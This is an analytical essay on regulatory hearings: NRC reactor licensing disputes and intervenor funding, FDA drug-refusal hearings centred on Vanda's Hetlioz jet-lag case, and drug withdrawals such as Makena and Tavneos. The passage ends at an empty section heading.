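Hearings did delay licences, by an average of six months across two dozen projects and by much longer at Shoreham and Seabrook. A year's dispute over an operating licence can cost far more than a year's dispute over a construction permit, because a company with a finished plant owes interest on billions of dollars and has no electricity to sell, whereas before construction it has spent relatively little. This is a good reason to settle as many issues as possible before building starts.

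Critics have a better argument about the effect on lenders. A bank deciding whether to finance a reactor considers the worst plausible outcome as well as the average one. If most hearings add six months but one in twenty adds four years, the bank may charge every project a higher rate, including those nobody ends up opposing. This cost is interest rather than delay, so a study of individual cases will miss it. A firm deadline for finishing hearings could reduce the cost even if it barely shortened the average hearing.

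It is unclear how much regulatory uncertainty contributed to financing delays in the 1970s. Ehrlich found that these delays seemed to have more to do with electric utilities' general financial problems. That finding came before Seabrook's owner went bankrupt with a finished reactor. Lenders in the 1980s had much more reason to worry about the last stage of licensing, though a dispute with a state government would have frightened them even without a licensing board.

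Companies also change their behaviour before anyone objects. An applicant that expects hostile experts to read its flood study may spend another six months improving it. The extra work comes before the NRC accepts the application, so it doesn't count as licensing delay, and it may shorten the staff's review by giving them fewer questions to ask. Companies also settle with opponents privately. Ehrlich warned that because of these settlements, people often understated both the delay and the safety benefits from public participation.

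Those six months of extra work are useful if the company finds, for example, that floodwater could reach the emergency generators, but wasted if it only adds 200 pages to protect itself against a lawyer's objection. Customers pay for those pages even though they don't make the plant safer.

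## What intervenors have changed, and who pays for them

Whether a hearing is worth a few months of delay depends on what it achieves. Intervenors have changed the result in several well-known nuclear cases, sometimes by finding things the agency's staff had not looked for. They have rarely stopped a plant by winning a ruling, and nearly all have had to pay their own costs.

### Environmental review at Calvert Cliffs

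The National Environmental Policy Act took effect in January 1970, and that December the Atomic Energy Commission issued rules for applying it to reactors. The commission's staff would write an environmental statement for each plant, but the licensing board would not consider it unless someone raised an environmental issue. Boards also had to accept other agencies' certificates on matters such as water pollution. Opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant, then under construction in Maryland, challenged these and two other parts of the rules in court.

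In *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. U.S. Atomic Energy Commission* (1971), the D.C. Circuit found fault with all four challenged parts of the Commission's environmental rules. The court saw no point in sending an environmental statement to a licensing board that was free to ignore it. The Commission may have assumed that an intervenor would come forward whenever its staff missed something serious, but the court called it unrealistic to expect that there would always be one with "the information, energy and money" to do so. Boards therefore had to check the environmental review even when nobody objected.

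The Commission did not appeal and published new rules on 3 September 1971, according to an agency history reprinted in *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 8* (Davis, 2019). The opponents gained much less at Calvert Cliffs itself. The magazine *Resources* reported that the Commission let construction continue that November while it carried out the new review. The plant opened a few years later.

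### The Claiborne enrichment plant

In 1991 Citizens Against Nuclear Trash opposed a plan by Louisiana Energy Services to enrich uranium in Claiborne Parish, Louisiana. The site lay between Forest Grove, which freed slaves had founded at the end of the Civil War, and Center Springs. About 250 people lived in the two communities, about 97 percent of them African American. The group contended that the company's environmental report had neglected the harm to these communities, including the closure of the road between them, and that the choice of site fitted a national pattern of putting hazardous facilities in minority areas. The company called this speculation, but the board admitted the contention for hearing.

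The NRC's staff concluded that race had played no part in choosing the site, but its witnesses conceded that they had relied on the company's account and had not evaluated each of the company's selection criteria. The group's expert, the sociologist Robert Bullard, took a map from the company's files and worked out who lived within a mile of 78 of the sites it had considered. On average, 28 percent of those residents were black. The figure rose to 37 percent for the sites left after the first cuts and 65 percent for the last six. At the chosen site it was 97 percent, the highest of all 78. The company's witnesses denied any bias but offered no statistics in reply.

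In *Louisiana Energy Services, L.P.* (1997), the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board denied the licence, though the company could amend its application and try again. The board ordered the staff to investigate how the company had chosen the site. It also found that the staff had overlooked the likely fall in local property values, and the residents without cars who would have to walk an extra 0.38 mile when the road moved. The board said the evidence was too incomplete to decide whether discrimination had occurred, but the campaign group NIRS announced that the board had denied the licence because the siting process violated a presidential order on environmental justice.

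In April 1998 the Commission cancelled the investigation into discrimination but upheld the findings about the road and property values. The company then withdrew its application, and in 2006 it obtained a licence for a plant in New Mexico.

The group's success depended on its access to the company's records and staff. It obtained the map through discovery, and it could use a siting consultant's sworn pre-hearing testimony, in which he spoke of protecting the "nice homes" around a lake near a rival site. Enrichment plants still had formal hearings. In an informal hearing, the group might have received the map but probably not the consultant's testimony.

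### Foreign ownership and a disputed restart

The Atomic Energy Act barred the NRC from licensing a reactor that a foreign company would own, control or dominate. UniStar, which applied in 2007 to build a third reactor at Calvert Cliffs, began as a joint venture between the American company Constellation and the French company EDF. Opponents won a hearing on whether UniStar's ownership broke the law, and their case became much stronger in November 2010, when EDF bought Constellation's half.

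On 30 August 2012 the board ruled for the intervenors without an evidentiary hearing, since nobody disputed who owned UniStar. It closed the case that November in its *Order (Terminating the Adjudicatory Proceeding)* (2012). In March 2013 the Commission refused to review the ruling, after UniStar had abandoned the project, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Denies UniStar's Petition for Review of Foreign-Ownership Issue*. It is hard to tell how much the intervenors contributed, because the staff had told UniStar in 2011 that it did not qualify. But the board's ruling settled a point that the company and the staff might otherwise have kept negotiating. The same contention would probably fail today, because in 2024 Congress relaxed the foreign-ownership prohibition for owners from many friendly countries, including France.

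The San Onofre case concerned whether there should be a hearing at all. Both working reactors at the plant, in southern California, had been shut since January 2012 because tubes in their new steam generators were wearing out too fast. In March the NRC's staff sent the operator, Southern California Edison, a letter confirming what the company would do before restarting them. Such a letter carries no right to a hearing, unlike a licence amendment. Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, argued that the NRC was in effect amending the licence by letter.

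On 13 May 2013 a licensing board largely agreed, concluding that the process for restarting one of the reactors was effectively a licence amendment proceeding (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *ASLB*, 2013). Less than four weeks later, Edison announced it would close both reactors for good, saying it could not tell when either might run again and that further proceedings could take more than a year. The Commission's staff argued that the board's ruling no longer mattered (*NRC Staff's Motion to Vacate the Licensing Board's Full Initial Decision, LBP-13-07*), and the Commission set the ruling aside.

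Friends of the Earth therefore got what it wanted without proving anything about the tubes' safety. The faulty generators were the main reason for the closure, but the prospect of a hearing made waiting more expensive. Supporters of hearings can argue that Edison should have had to defend its restart plan in public, while critics can argue that the delay decided the matter before anyone had examined the plan.

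### A refusal that lasted nine months

In January 1984 a licensing board refused to let Commonwealth Edison operate its nearly finished Byron plant in Illinois. The company had won on seven of the eight issues but had failed to prove that its quality assurance was adequate (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 1984). Quality assurance is the system of inspections and records that shows whether builders have followed the design. The League of Women Voters of Rockford, an intervenor, said that its lawyer had used limited resources to expose serious deficiencies that would not otherwise have been litigated.

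According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *ALAB-770* (1984), an NRC appeal board returned the case to the licensing board in May for more evidence, and the Commission voted 5–0 not to review that decision. The licensing board then heard evidence about the company's reinspection of earlier work at the site. In October it accepted this evidence, reversed its own decision and authorised the licence. The intervenors failed to stop Byron, but they made the company defend its inspection results under questioning before it could start the reactor.

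### How often intervenors win

Hansell warned in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proceedings*, a 1982 guide for intervenors, that the NRC had never denied a utility a licence for a nuclear plant. The Byron denial came two years later and was only temporary. In *On Fukushima Anniversary, NRC Commissioners Uphold Denial Of License* (PR Newswire, 2013), the groups that had opposed the new Calvert Cliffs reactor counted Claiborne as the first denial. Even with Byron included, that is very few denials for an agency that began work in 1975.

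Outright refusals are an incomplete measure, because a company with a weak application can revise or withdraw it before a board rules. But *Citizen Groups and the Nuclear Power Controversy* (1974), an early study of the whole process, was also discouraging. The political scientist Steven Ebbin and the physicist Raphael Kasper interviewed more than 100 people and spent 48 days at hearings for it. They followed the construction case at Midland, the operating case at Vermont Yankee and a national rulemaking on emergency cooling systems.

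Ebbin and Kasper concluded that the hearings had failed and were heavily weighted against citizens, according to Dick Duffey's 1975 review in *Nuclear Technology*. Citizens and their lawyers lacked technical knowledge, and even the scientists who helped them lacked data. Long, bitter exchanges between lawyers were a poor way to settle engineering questions. In Duffey's summary, the testimony led to some changes in the plants but mostly made the cases longer. Ebbin and Kasper wanted the government to fund independent centres to assess projects' environmental effects, and to hold more hearings on problems common to many reactors. They described three unusually hard-fought disputes under the old Atomic Energy Commission, so their verdict may be too harsh for an ordinary case.

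Some of the judges had a higher opinion of intervenors. In a 1974 decision about the River Bend plant in Louisiana, an appeal board wrote that intervenors had been the first to raise many of the substantial safety and environmental issues that boards had examined. In 1981 B. Paul Cotter, who headed the licensing board panel, told a commissioner that staff and applicants prepared their reports more carefully when they knew others would examine the work in public. These judges had seen many more cases than Ebbin and Kasper, though they also had a professional interest in believing hearings were useful.

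### Settlements and other effects outside the rulings

Opponents have won some of their largest concessions in private agreements, which are not included in a count of contentions won and lost. In 1971 the first owner of the Palisades nuclear plant agreed to add cooling towers and equipment to reduce radioactive discharges, and the intervenors dropped their opposition to the plant's licence. In the 2017 settlement over Indian Point, Entergy promised to close both reactors by 2021, and New York State withdrew its objections to renewing their licences.

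Hansell thought the prospect of cross-examination usually made the NRC staff's review more thorough. One of his examples was the proposed Black Fox plant in Oklahoma. Persistent intervenors drew attention to a water permit that would have allowed the plant to release radioactive material into a river three miles above the water intake of a large Tulsa suburb. Officials had already issued the permit, though another official might have caught the mistake later.

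Intervenors can get too much credit for cancelled plants. The owner of the proposed Bailly reactor in Indiana obtained a construction permit over their objections and later abandoned the project. Hansell cited this as an example of litigation working with other forces, but he also mentioned rising costs and a reduced need for power.

### Why the NRC does not pay

An intervenor usually needs an expert to support a contention and a lawyer to argue it at the hearing. An engineer who charges $300 an hour and spends 200 hours on a case costs $60,000, and legal fees are extra. The applicant has similar expenses, but a utility can pass them on to its customers, as Ebbin and Kasper complained. A neighbour who opposes the plant may therefore help pay for both sides. The state and local governments that opposed the Shoreham and Seabrook plants could pay lawyers out of taxes, which most citizens' groups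 can't do.

In the 1970s federal agencies began to consider funding intervenors. In 1975 Congress let the Federal Trade Commission pay lawyers and expert witnesses for indigent parties whose interests nobody else would adequately represent, and provided $1 million, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Agency Funding of Indigent Public Interest Intervenors in Administrative Proceedings*. In 1976 the Comptroller General, who advises on the lawful use of federal money, said that the NRC could also fund intervenors if it needed their help and they could not afford to take part. The NRC declined that November because it thought Congress should decide whether to spend public money this way.

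In 1980 Congress used the law that funds the NRC to prohibit the agency from paying intervenors' expenses. The agency had just begun a trial of giving intervenors free hearing transcripts, and it had to stop. Congress renewed the ban each year and in 1992 extended it to all later energy and water appropriations. The D.C. Circuit has also held that the ban prevents the NRC from reimbursing intervenors under the Equal Access to Justice Act, which lets some parties recover their legal costs after winning against the government. Congress did, however, give Nevada money to take part in the licensing of the Yucca Mountain waste repository.

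People who support the ban say that taxpayers should not have to fund opposition to projects that many of them want, and that the NRC's staff already represent the public. The case of the new Calvert Cliffs reactor supports the second argument, since the staff reached the same conclusion as the intervenors, but the Claiborne case weakens it, since the staff had accepted the company's account of how it chose the site.

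### Paying before the hearing or after it

The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, which licenses reactors, has run a participant funding programme since 2011. The Commission recovers much of its costs from the companies it regulates. Members of the public, non-profit groups and Indigenous peoples apply before a hearing, and an outside committee recommends who should get money and how much. Applicants should have a direct interest in the project, or local or Indigenous knowledge of the area, and must offer information that would help the Commission decide. Grants typically range from a few thousand to tens of thousands of Canadian dollars, which can pay for a short expert report and travel but not for years of litigation.

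Canadian hearings need less money because they are much less like trials. Participants file written comments, and some give a talk, usually about ten minutes long, after which the commissioners may ask questions. Participants do not cross-examine the company's witnesses. Environmental groups complain that the grants are small and leave too little time for technical work. The agency also decides which criticisms of its own work to fund, though an outside committee advises it.

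California pays participants afterwards, and pays much more. Its Public Utilities Commission sets the rates of private electricity companies and has compensated intervenors under a state law since the 1980s. A group that represents customers must give notice early in the case that it intends to claim compensation. It must show significant financial hardship, for example because each member has too little at stake to justify the expense. It must also have made a "substantial contribution", meaning that the commission adopted at least part of its factual or legal argument or its recommendations. The utility then pays for the group's lawyers and experts at market rates and recovers the money from its customers. A single award in a large case can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars, and awards total millions of dollars a year.

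This gives groups a reason to choose arguments that might persuade the commission. It also favours established organisations that can afford to work for a year or more without knowing whether they will be paid. The commission has often missed its 75-day deadline for deciding claims. Utilities complain that intervenors repeat the work of the state's own consumer advocate, although the law does not allow payment for mere duplication.

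Nobody has tried California's test in a federal reactor case, and it would produce odd results there. At Claiborne, the intervenors could probably have recovered the cost of their evidence on the road and property values. They would have had a harder time recovering the cost of Bullard's analysis of the 78 sites, because the Commission later cancelled the investigation that the board had ordered in response to it.

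## How a company contests the refusal of a drug

Unlike most intervenors in reactor cases, drug companies can usually afford lawyers and experts. The FDA has sometimes held hearings on withdrawing approved drugs, but the hearings that section 505 offers companies when the agency proposes to refuse a drug almost never happen. In March 2026 the FDA agreed to hold a refusal hearing for Vanda Pharmaceuticals, a small company that had been seeking approval since 2018 for a new use of its sleep drug Hetlioz. It was the first drug approval hearing in more than forty years, according to Vanda's *Vanda Announces FDA Grants Landmark Hearing for HETLIOZ® in Jet Lag Disorder* (2026).

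### From application to final order

The FDA takes 60 days after an application arrives to check whether it is complete enough to review, and then starts counting its 180 days. The decision often takes longer than that. Companies pay fees that fund much of the review, and in return the agency aims to decide most standard applications for new ingredients within ten months of the filing date.

If the reviewers find a defect that could prevent approval, the FDA sends the company a complete response letter with every specific deficiency they found and, where possible, a recommended remedy, such as another trial. The company can correct the problems and resubmit, withdraw the application, or stand by it and request an opportunity for a hearing, as the D.C. Circuit explained in *Nostrum Pharmaceuticals, LLC v. United States Food and Drug Administration* (2022). If the company does nothing for a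 year, the FDA may treat the application as withdrawn.

The company can also use the FDA's internal dispute resolution process, which takes a scientific disagreement to more senior officials. These officials can overrule the reviewers, but they work for the same agency, and no independent judge hears the dispute.

When a company requests an opportunity for a hearing, the FDA has 60 days under its regulations to either approve the application or issue a notice of opportunity for hearing. The agency publishes the notice, with its grounds for refusal, in the Federal Register. The company then has 30 days to request the hearing itself and 60 days to file the studies and expert statements that it thinks justify one.

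The FDA's Center for Drug Evaluation and Research (CDER) reviews drug applications. When a company requests a hearing, CDER's director analyses the request and drafts an order for the Commissioner, who heads the FDA, though another senior official may sign the decision. The Commissioner can grant a hearing if there is a "genuine and substantial issue of fact" or if he thinks a hearing would be in the public interest. Otherwise he can refuse the drug on the written record, which is called administrative summary judgment.

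The FDA's rules in 21 CFR Part 12 govern the hearing, which resembles a formal reactor hearing more than an informal one. An administrative law judge can preside. CDER defends the proposed refusal, and the company has to prove that the drug is safe and effective. CDER must disclose the relevant factual documents in its files, including those that hurt its case. Witnesses mostly testify in writing, but the judge can allow oral cross-examination where written evidence is not enough. The judge then issues an initial decision, which can be appealed to the Commissioner. The company can appeal a final order refusing the drug to a federal court of appeals, whether the order follows a hearing or summary judgment.

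### Why most companies stop at the letter

Most companies that receive a complete response letter do not pursue a hearing, according to Vanda Pharmaceuticals' (2024) complaint against the FDA. Many have no reason to, because they can fix a problem such as a dirty factory or a missing test faster than they can argue about it. Even a company that thinks the reviewers are wrong may prefer to run another trial, since new results might satisfy them and a hearing would mostly be about the old ones. The company also loses patent time while it argues.

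Companies have had very little chance of getting a hearing. Vanda's chief executive, Mihael Polymeropoulos, said in 2025 that the FDA had denied every hearing request on the approval of a new drug for at least a decade, according to Pharmaceutical Executive's *Court Overturns FDA Decision Reject Vanda Pharmaceutical Jet Lag Disorder Treatment*. Vanda's experience gives little support to the worry that contesting a refusal will annoy the agency that judges a company's next product. The FDA approved Vanda's motion-sickness drug, Nereus, about a week before it refused Hetlioz for jet lag again in January 2026, according to BioSpace's *Vanda Slides After FDA Again Rejects Hetlioz For Jet Lag*.

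Companies can't avoid the hearing process by suing over the letter. Nostrum, a generic drug maker, tried this with theophylline, an asthma drug whose effective dose is close to a toxic one. To sell a new 450-milligram tablet, it had to show that patients would absorb its version much as they absorbed the original. Nostrum submitted studies in which each volunteer took one dose of each product. In July 2020 the FDA asked for a stricter study in which each volunteer would take both products twice, to show whether absorption varied from one dose to the next. Nostrum thought this unreasonable and asked the D.C. Circuit that December to overturn the letter.

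In June 2022 the D.C. Circuit dismissed the case without deciding who was right about the studies. Section 505 lets the court review only an order refusing an application, and the FDA had not yet issued one. Nostrum argued that the FDA had in effect already refused, because Nostrum would not run the new study. The court replied that the company could still request a hearing, and that the FDA might then approve the application unchanged. Nostrum had also weakened its argument by resubmitting the application in March 2021 and telling the court that a favourable answer from the FDA might end the lawsuit.

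The court followed the statute's wording closely, but the result is awkward for companies. A company has to ask the FDA to formally reject its application, and then wait for it to do so, before a judge can consider whether the agency's demands were reasonable.

### Where summary judgment came from

The efficacy requirement that Congress added in 1962 also applied to drugs already on the market. The FDA asked the National Academy of Sciences to review about 4,000 products. The Academy's panels examined roughly 16,500 claims about what the drugs could do and found that about 70 percent lacked the evidence the law now required. The FDA then had to withdraw many approvals, and each manufacturer had a right to an opportunity for a hearing.

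In May 1970 the FDA issued regulations describing an adequate and well-controlled study, which among other things had to compare the drug with a control. The agency would hold a hearing only if a manufacturer offered evidence that might meet this standard. The company Hynson, Westcott and Dunning challenged this rule after the FDA refused it a hearing on Lutrexin, a drug for premature labour and threatened miscarriage.

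The Supreme Court upheld the procedure in *Weinberger v. Hynson* in 1973. It held that the FDA does not have to hold a hearing when "it appears conclusively" from the company's own submission that the application cannot succeed. An agency may set out a statute's requirements in rules and deny a hearing to anyone who plainly fails to meet them. The justices also reasoned that if the FDA had to hold a hearing on every questionable drug, including many hopeless ones, it could not carry out Congress's aim of removing ineffective drugs from the market.

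Hynson nevertheless got its hearing, because a majority of the justices thought its evidence on Lutrexin justified one. Summary judgment was therefore meant only for hopeless cases. But the FDA decides which cases are hopeless, and by then it has already concluded that the drug should not be approved.

Courts review the FDA's decision to refuse a drug without a hearing more strictly when the agency relies on a vague standard, as the D.C. Circuit explained in *Vanda Pharmaceuticals, Inc. v. United States Food and Drug Administration* (2025). If a regulation says precisely what a study must contain and the company's study lacks it, the court will readily accept a refusal without a hearing. If the FDA relies on a general standard, such as "substantial evidence", it has to show that the company's evidence is conclusively deficient. The maker of the animal drug Proban won on this basis in 1979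 because its experts and the FDA's disagreed about what the trials meant.

An agency can therefore avoid some hearings by writing more precise rules, which also tell companies in advance what to test. If a regulator of AI models required a particular test by rule, it could refuse, without much argument, a model that had not been given the test. It would find a hearing harder to avoid if it required only adequate evidence of safety.

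### Vanda's jet-lag application

Hetlioz (tasimelteon) already had approval for two rare conditions. One is a disorder, found mostly in blind people, in which the body clock drifts out of step with the 24-hour day. The other is disturbed sleep in people with Smith-Magenis syndrome, a genetic disorder. Approval for jet lag would have opened a far larger market.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2018 | Vanda applies for approval to market Hetlioz for jet lag |
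| 2019 | The FDA sends a complete response letter |
| June 2022 | Vanda requests an opportunity for a hearing |
| October 2022 | The FDA publishes its notice of opportunity for hearing |
| November 2022 | Vanda requests the hearing |
| January 2024 | A district court tells the FDA to decide the application or begin a hearing by 5 March |
| 29 February 2024 | The FDA refuses the application without a hearing |
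| 15 August 2025 | The D.C. Circuit rules that the FDA wrongly denied the hearing |
| January 2026 | The FDA turns down the application again after another review |
| 2 March 2026 | The FDA grants a hearing |

When the district court ruled, the application had been pending for "almost 2,000 days", according to Fierce Pharma's *Vanda touts 'landmark' win over FDA in yearslong dispute*. The FDA was not responsible for all of that time, since nearly three years passed between the letter and Vanda's first request for an opportunity for a hearing. During those years, the company met repeatedly with officials and lost two internal appeals. But by the ruling, more than 500 days had passed since that request, and the usual 120-day limit between notice and hearing had long expired.

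The district court let the FDA choose between a decision and a hearing. The agency issued its refusal five days before the deadline, so Vanda got a faster answer but still had no hearing.

### What the experts disagreed about

Vanda relied mainly on three trials. For the primary measurements, researchers recorded brain activity to determine how easily participants fell asleep and stayed asleep. For the secondary measurements, participants rated how alert they felt on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale and the Visual Analog Scale.

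The FDA defined jet lag as having two parts: disturbed sleep or sleepiness, and some impairment the next day, such as difficulty functioning. It argued that Vanda had measured only the first. The agency said nobody could assume that the sleepiness ratings measured impairment, because a traveller might feel sleepy and still drive safely.

Vanda answered with statements from several experts. Two of them, Daniel Combs and Thomas Roth, said that scores on the two scales were closely related to how well people functioned during the day, and cited studies. The FDA objected that some of these studies had used Swedish or Chinese volunteers, and that one had labelled the points on the sleepiness scale slightly differently. It also doubted that participants would understand that "rather alert" meant less alert than "alert", even on a numbered scale.

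The FDA had a more serious objection to the statistics, because Vanda had not specified in advance how it would analyse some of the secondary results. A researcher who can choose the analysis after seeing the data is more likely to find an effect that does not exist. Another of Vanda's experts, Dr Platt, analysed the three trials together and concluded that the risk of a false positive was negligible. The FDA's final decision did not directly discuss his analysis, apart from a footnote referring to CDER's reply.

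The agency also questioned the primary measurements. One covered only the first two-thirds of the night, while insomnia studies normally measure the whole night. Vanda's experts replied that jet lag mainly disturbs the early part of the night, because by the last third the traveller's body clock has reached night-time and sleeping is easier.

### Which arguments failed

Vanda's broadest argument was that the FDA had to hold a hearing for any company that requested one. Under section 505, if the applicant accepts the opportunity for a hearing, it "shall commence" within a set time. The D.C. Circuit read this as a deadline for hearings that take place, not a requirement to hold one for every applicant. In *Hynson*, the Supreme Court had allowed summary judgment under very similar wording in the same section's provisions on withdrawing approval, and the same practical reason for allowing it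 applied to new drugs.

The court also rejected the argument that Vanda needed to prove only that Hetlioz helped people sleep. The FDA had taken its definition of jet lag from the standard international manual of sleep disorders, which describes impaired daytime function as an essential feature. Vanda pointed out that the FDA had not demanded similar proof for other sleep drugs, but the court found that the agency had explained the difference.

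As a fallback, Vanda had asked the FDA to approve Hetlioz only for the insomnia that comes with jet lag. The agency often considers narrower uses, but Vanda asked only after the complete response letter, and the court accepted the FDA's policy of refusing requests made that late. A company that fears a refusal therefore has good reason to propose its fallback before that letter.

Vanda's last unsuccessful argument was that the FDA's Principal Deputy Commissioner, who signed the refusal, was not validly appointed under the Constitution to make such a decision. The court did not rule on this because Vanda had never raised it with the agency. A court can decline to consider any objection that a company did not first raise with the agency.

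Vanda won on the narrower question of whether its own case deserved a hearing. The court accepted that the FDA could have refused one if the trials had provided no evidence about impairment. But Vanda had submitted detailed expert reasoning with supporting studies, and the FDA had mostly dismissed it as assumption. The FDA's objections to the studies were reasons to doubt Vanda's experts, which confirmed that the two sides disagreed about facts. The judges sent the case back to the FDA without giving an opinion on whether Hetlioz works.

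In *The Demise of FDA's Administrative Summary Judgment Standard* (2025), the law firm Arnold & Porter said the ruling could prompt many challenges to what it called the FDA's routine denial of hearings. The title overstates the change, since the court upheld summary judgment and applied a test from the 1970s. In practice, though, a company with reputable experts and a real scientific argument should now find it much easier to get a hearing. Lawyers at Hogan Lovells suggested that the FDA might also try harder to resolve disputes soon after the letter.

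### After the ruling

After the ruling, Vanda and the FDA agreed in October 2025 to pause the proceedings instead of going straight to a hearing, according to Fierce Pharma's *Vanda and the FDA make nice, agreeing to squash several disputes*. During the pause, the FDA would review the application again. It promised a decision by 7 January 2026 and agreed to consider narrower uses related to sleep.

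The FDA refused again. According to Vanda Pharmaceuticals (2026), the agency acknowledged positive results but thought the trials were too unlike real travel. In the laboratory trials, researchers had moved people's bedtimes forward by five or eight hours. Passengers on a flight also cope with lower oxygen pressure, noise, changing light and cramped seats. Vanda replied that shifting bedtimes reproduces the main cause of jet lag, a body clock out of step with local time, without the distractions of travel.

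The FDA had already raised this objection in its 2024 decision, when it complained that two of the three trials took place in a laboratory and that one trial had too few participants. The D.C. Circuit had said in a footnote that these points also raised factual disputes. After the second refusal, the FDA would have struggled to explain why the case did not need a hearing, and it granted one on 2 March.

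The FDA's formal notice, *Vanda Pharmaceuticals, Inc.; Grant of Hearing Request Regarding a Proposal To Refuse* (2026), appeared on 3 June. It set a prehearing conference for 20 July and a 3 August deadline for disclosing evidence. The FDA had apparently not announced a decision by the end of October 2026, eight years after Vanda applied.

A hearing is not obviously the best way to settle this dispute. A large trial with real flights would be a better way to find out whether Hetlioz helps people after a flight than having lawyers question sleep researchers. But the legal question is whether experts could fairly conclude from the existing trials that the drug works. If they could, the FDA has no right to make Vanda pay for another trial. An independent judge is better placed to decide whether they could than the officials who have already refused the drug.

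### Other challenges to the procedure

Vanda has sued the FDA so often that the FDA Law Blog's *Vanda Lay Litigation Industries Inc* (2024) includes a table of its cases. Two of the disputes concern how the agency handles all refusals, not just the evidence on one drug.

In February 2024 Vanda Pharmaceuticals challenged the rules on complete response letters, after waiting 278 days for a decision on Hetlioz for insomnia. The statute gives the FDA 180 days to decide unless the company agrees to more. The FDA's regulations treat a company that receives a complete response letter as having agreed to an extension until it resubmits or withdraws its application, or requests an opportunity for a hearing. Vanda argued that the agency cannot create a company's consent by regulation. It also objected to the 60 days that pass before the FDA files an application, and noted that the agency reviews applications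 in six months for companies with a special voucher, which companies can buy from one another for around $100 million.

Vanda has a strong textual argument. A week and a half earlier, in the jet-lag case, the district court had said that the FDA's regulations conflicted with "the tighter statutory requirements". But many companies probably prefer a complete response letter to a formal notice, because the letter gives them time to fix the application without a legal dispute. Congress could preserve that choice by letting each company decide, after it receives the letter, whether to pause the FDA's deadline. The FDA was still sending these letters in January 2026, when Vanda received another.

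The other dispute is about who may refuse a drug. Vanda claims that the official who rejected tradipitant, its drug for a stomach disorder, lacked the constitutional appointment needed to do so. The FDA later approved Nereus, whose active ingredient is tradipitant, for motion sickness. *Judge Says Vanda-FDA Appointments Fight Likely Ripe* (Foretek, 2026) reports that on 14 July 2026 a district judge said he probably had the power to hear the case, though he wondered whether a recent Supreme Court decision might defeat it. Less than a week later, *Vanda's NDA Rejection Challenge Can't Be Heard At DC Court* (Kim, 2026) reported that the judge had lost that power because Vanda had already made the same argument in the D.C. Circuit.

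The FDA has meanwhile asked Congress, in its 2027 budget request, to drop the 180-day limit and replace the formal hearing with an internal appeal, according to RTTNews' *Vanda Urges FDA To Withdraw Proposal Extending Drug Review Timelines*. Vanda wants the agency to withdraw the proposal. The change to the deadline would make little difference to most companies, because the FDA already takes longer than 180 days. Losing the hearing would matter more, even though companies almost never get one, because the possibility of having to defend a refusal before an independent judge gives the agency a reason to answer a company's evidence properly.

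### What outsiders can do

Only the company can demand this hearing, but once the FDA grants one, outsiders can easily take part. In the Hetlioz case, "any person" who wanted to participate could file a notice by 6 July 2026. They did not need to show anything like the personal stake or the detailed contention that the NRC requires, so a sleep researcher with no connection to Vanda could join on either side.

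They would not become a party, however. Under Part 12, a participant who is not a party may attend the hearing, submit written testimony and other evidence, and present oral argument. Such participants may not cross-examine witnesses or send the parties written questions unless the presiding officer gives them extra rights to protect their interests or to get a full account of the facts. They must also disclose any relevant information they have. This seems a sensible compromise for a scientific dispute, because an outside expert can contribute a study without every participant questioning every witness.

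None of this helps an outsider who fears that a drug will be wrongly approved, because an approval involves no hearing to join. The outsider must use other routes, such as written petitions.

Until recently, the FDA generally kept its letters turning down drugs confidential, so outsiders often knew only the reasons that the company chose to announce. In a 2015 study in the *BMJ*, Peter Lurie and colleagues at the FDA compared 61 of these letters with the companies' press releases. The companies had issued no press release about 11 of the letters, and overall they had disclosed only 14 percent of the points the FDA made. In seven letters, the FDA reported higher death rates among people taking the drug, but only one company mentioned this.

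In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 letters, mostly about products it had since approved. That September it released 89 more, including some about pending or withdrawn applications, and promised to publish new letters soon after sending them. It removes trade secrets and other confidential information first.

Outside experts can now read the FDA's objections while a company is still deciding whether to resubmit. They can point out a problem the reviewers missed, or argue that the reviewers are asking for too much. Patients in a trial can check whether the company has described the refusal honestly. But the FDA does not publish the full trial data with its refusal letter, so an outsider may know why the agency refused a drug and still be unable to judge whether the decision was right.

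## How an approval is withdrawn: Avastin, Makena and the 2022 reform

A company can usually keep selling an approved drug while it fights the FDA's attempt to withdraw it, so it profits from delay, whereas it cannot sell a new drug while disputing the agency's refusal to approve it. Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth, stayed on the American market for four years after a large trial failed to show any benefit. In 2022 Congress replaced the kind of hearing that had caused part of that delay, but only for drugs that the FDA had approved early on incomplete evidence.

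### Ordinary withdrawal

Under section 505, the FDA must withdraw an approval if it finds that new evidence shows the drug is unsafe, that substantial evidence of effectiveness is lacking, or that the application contained an untrue statement of a material fact. The procedure is much like the one for refusals, except that CDER, the agency's drug centre, starts it by proposing withdrawal. Companies often take a drug off the market before that happens, as Merck did with the painkiller Vioxx in 2004.

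A company that contests a withdrawal can keep its approval for years. In October 2016 CDER proposed to withdraw a long-acting generic version of methylphenidate, a drug for attention deficit disorder, because it doubted that the tablets worked in the same way as the brand. FDA (2016) gave the manufacturer, Kremers Urban, until 17 November to request a hearing. RAPS (2026) reports that the agency granted one in August 2026, almost ten years after the proposal. The agency had already stopped rating the tablets as interchangeable with the brand, which did not require a hearing.

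Amgen's Tavneos is a more serious case. The drug treats a rare disease in which the immune system attacks blood vessels, often in the kidneys. The FDA asked Amgen to withdraw it in January 2026 and, after Amgen refused, formally proposed withdrawal in April. According to UA.News' *FDA proposes withdrawing Tavneos approval in the US*, the FDA links Tavneos to eight deaths and dozens of hospitalisations. It also believes employees of the drug's original developer reassessed some patients' results after learning who had received the drug, and did not tell the agency. BioSpace's *Amgen continues to defend Tavneos as global regulatory pressure mounts* puts the number of reassessed patients at nine.

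Amgen says the reassessment corrected a small number of errors. The company commissioned researchers at Duke University to judge the results again without knowing which treatment each patient had received, and they found that Tavneos worked as well as the steroid prednisone at 26 weeks. With its hearing request, Amgen also submitted 71 studies of patients in ordinary care and accounts from people who had been able to cut down on steroids, according to BioSpace's *Amgen deploys patients to defend troubled Tavneos in FDA hearing request*. These arguments may deserve a hearing, but Amgen also has a financial reason not to hurry. It sold $459 million worth of Tavneos in 2025, 92 percent of it in the United States, or about $8 million a week in U.S. sales.

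The European Union formally cancelled the drug's authorisation in August 2026 (Kansteiner, 2026, *Tavneos trial flagged for 'serious breaches' of protocol*). In late October the American case was still at the proposal stage.

### Why the drug stays on sale

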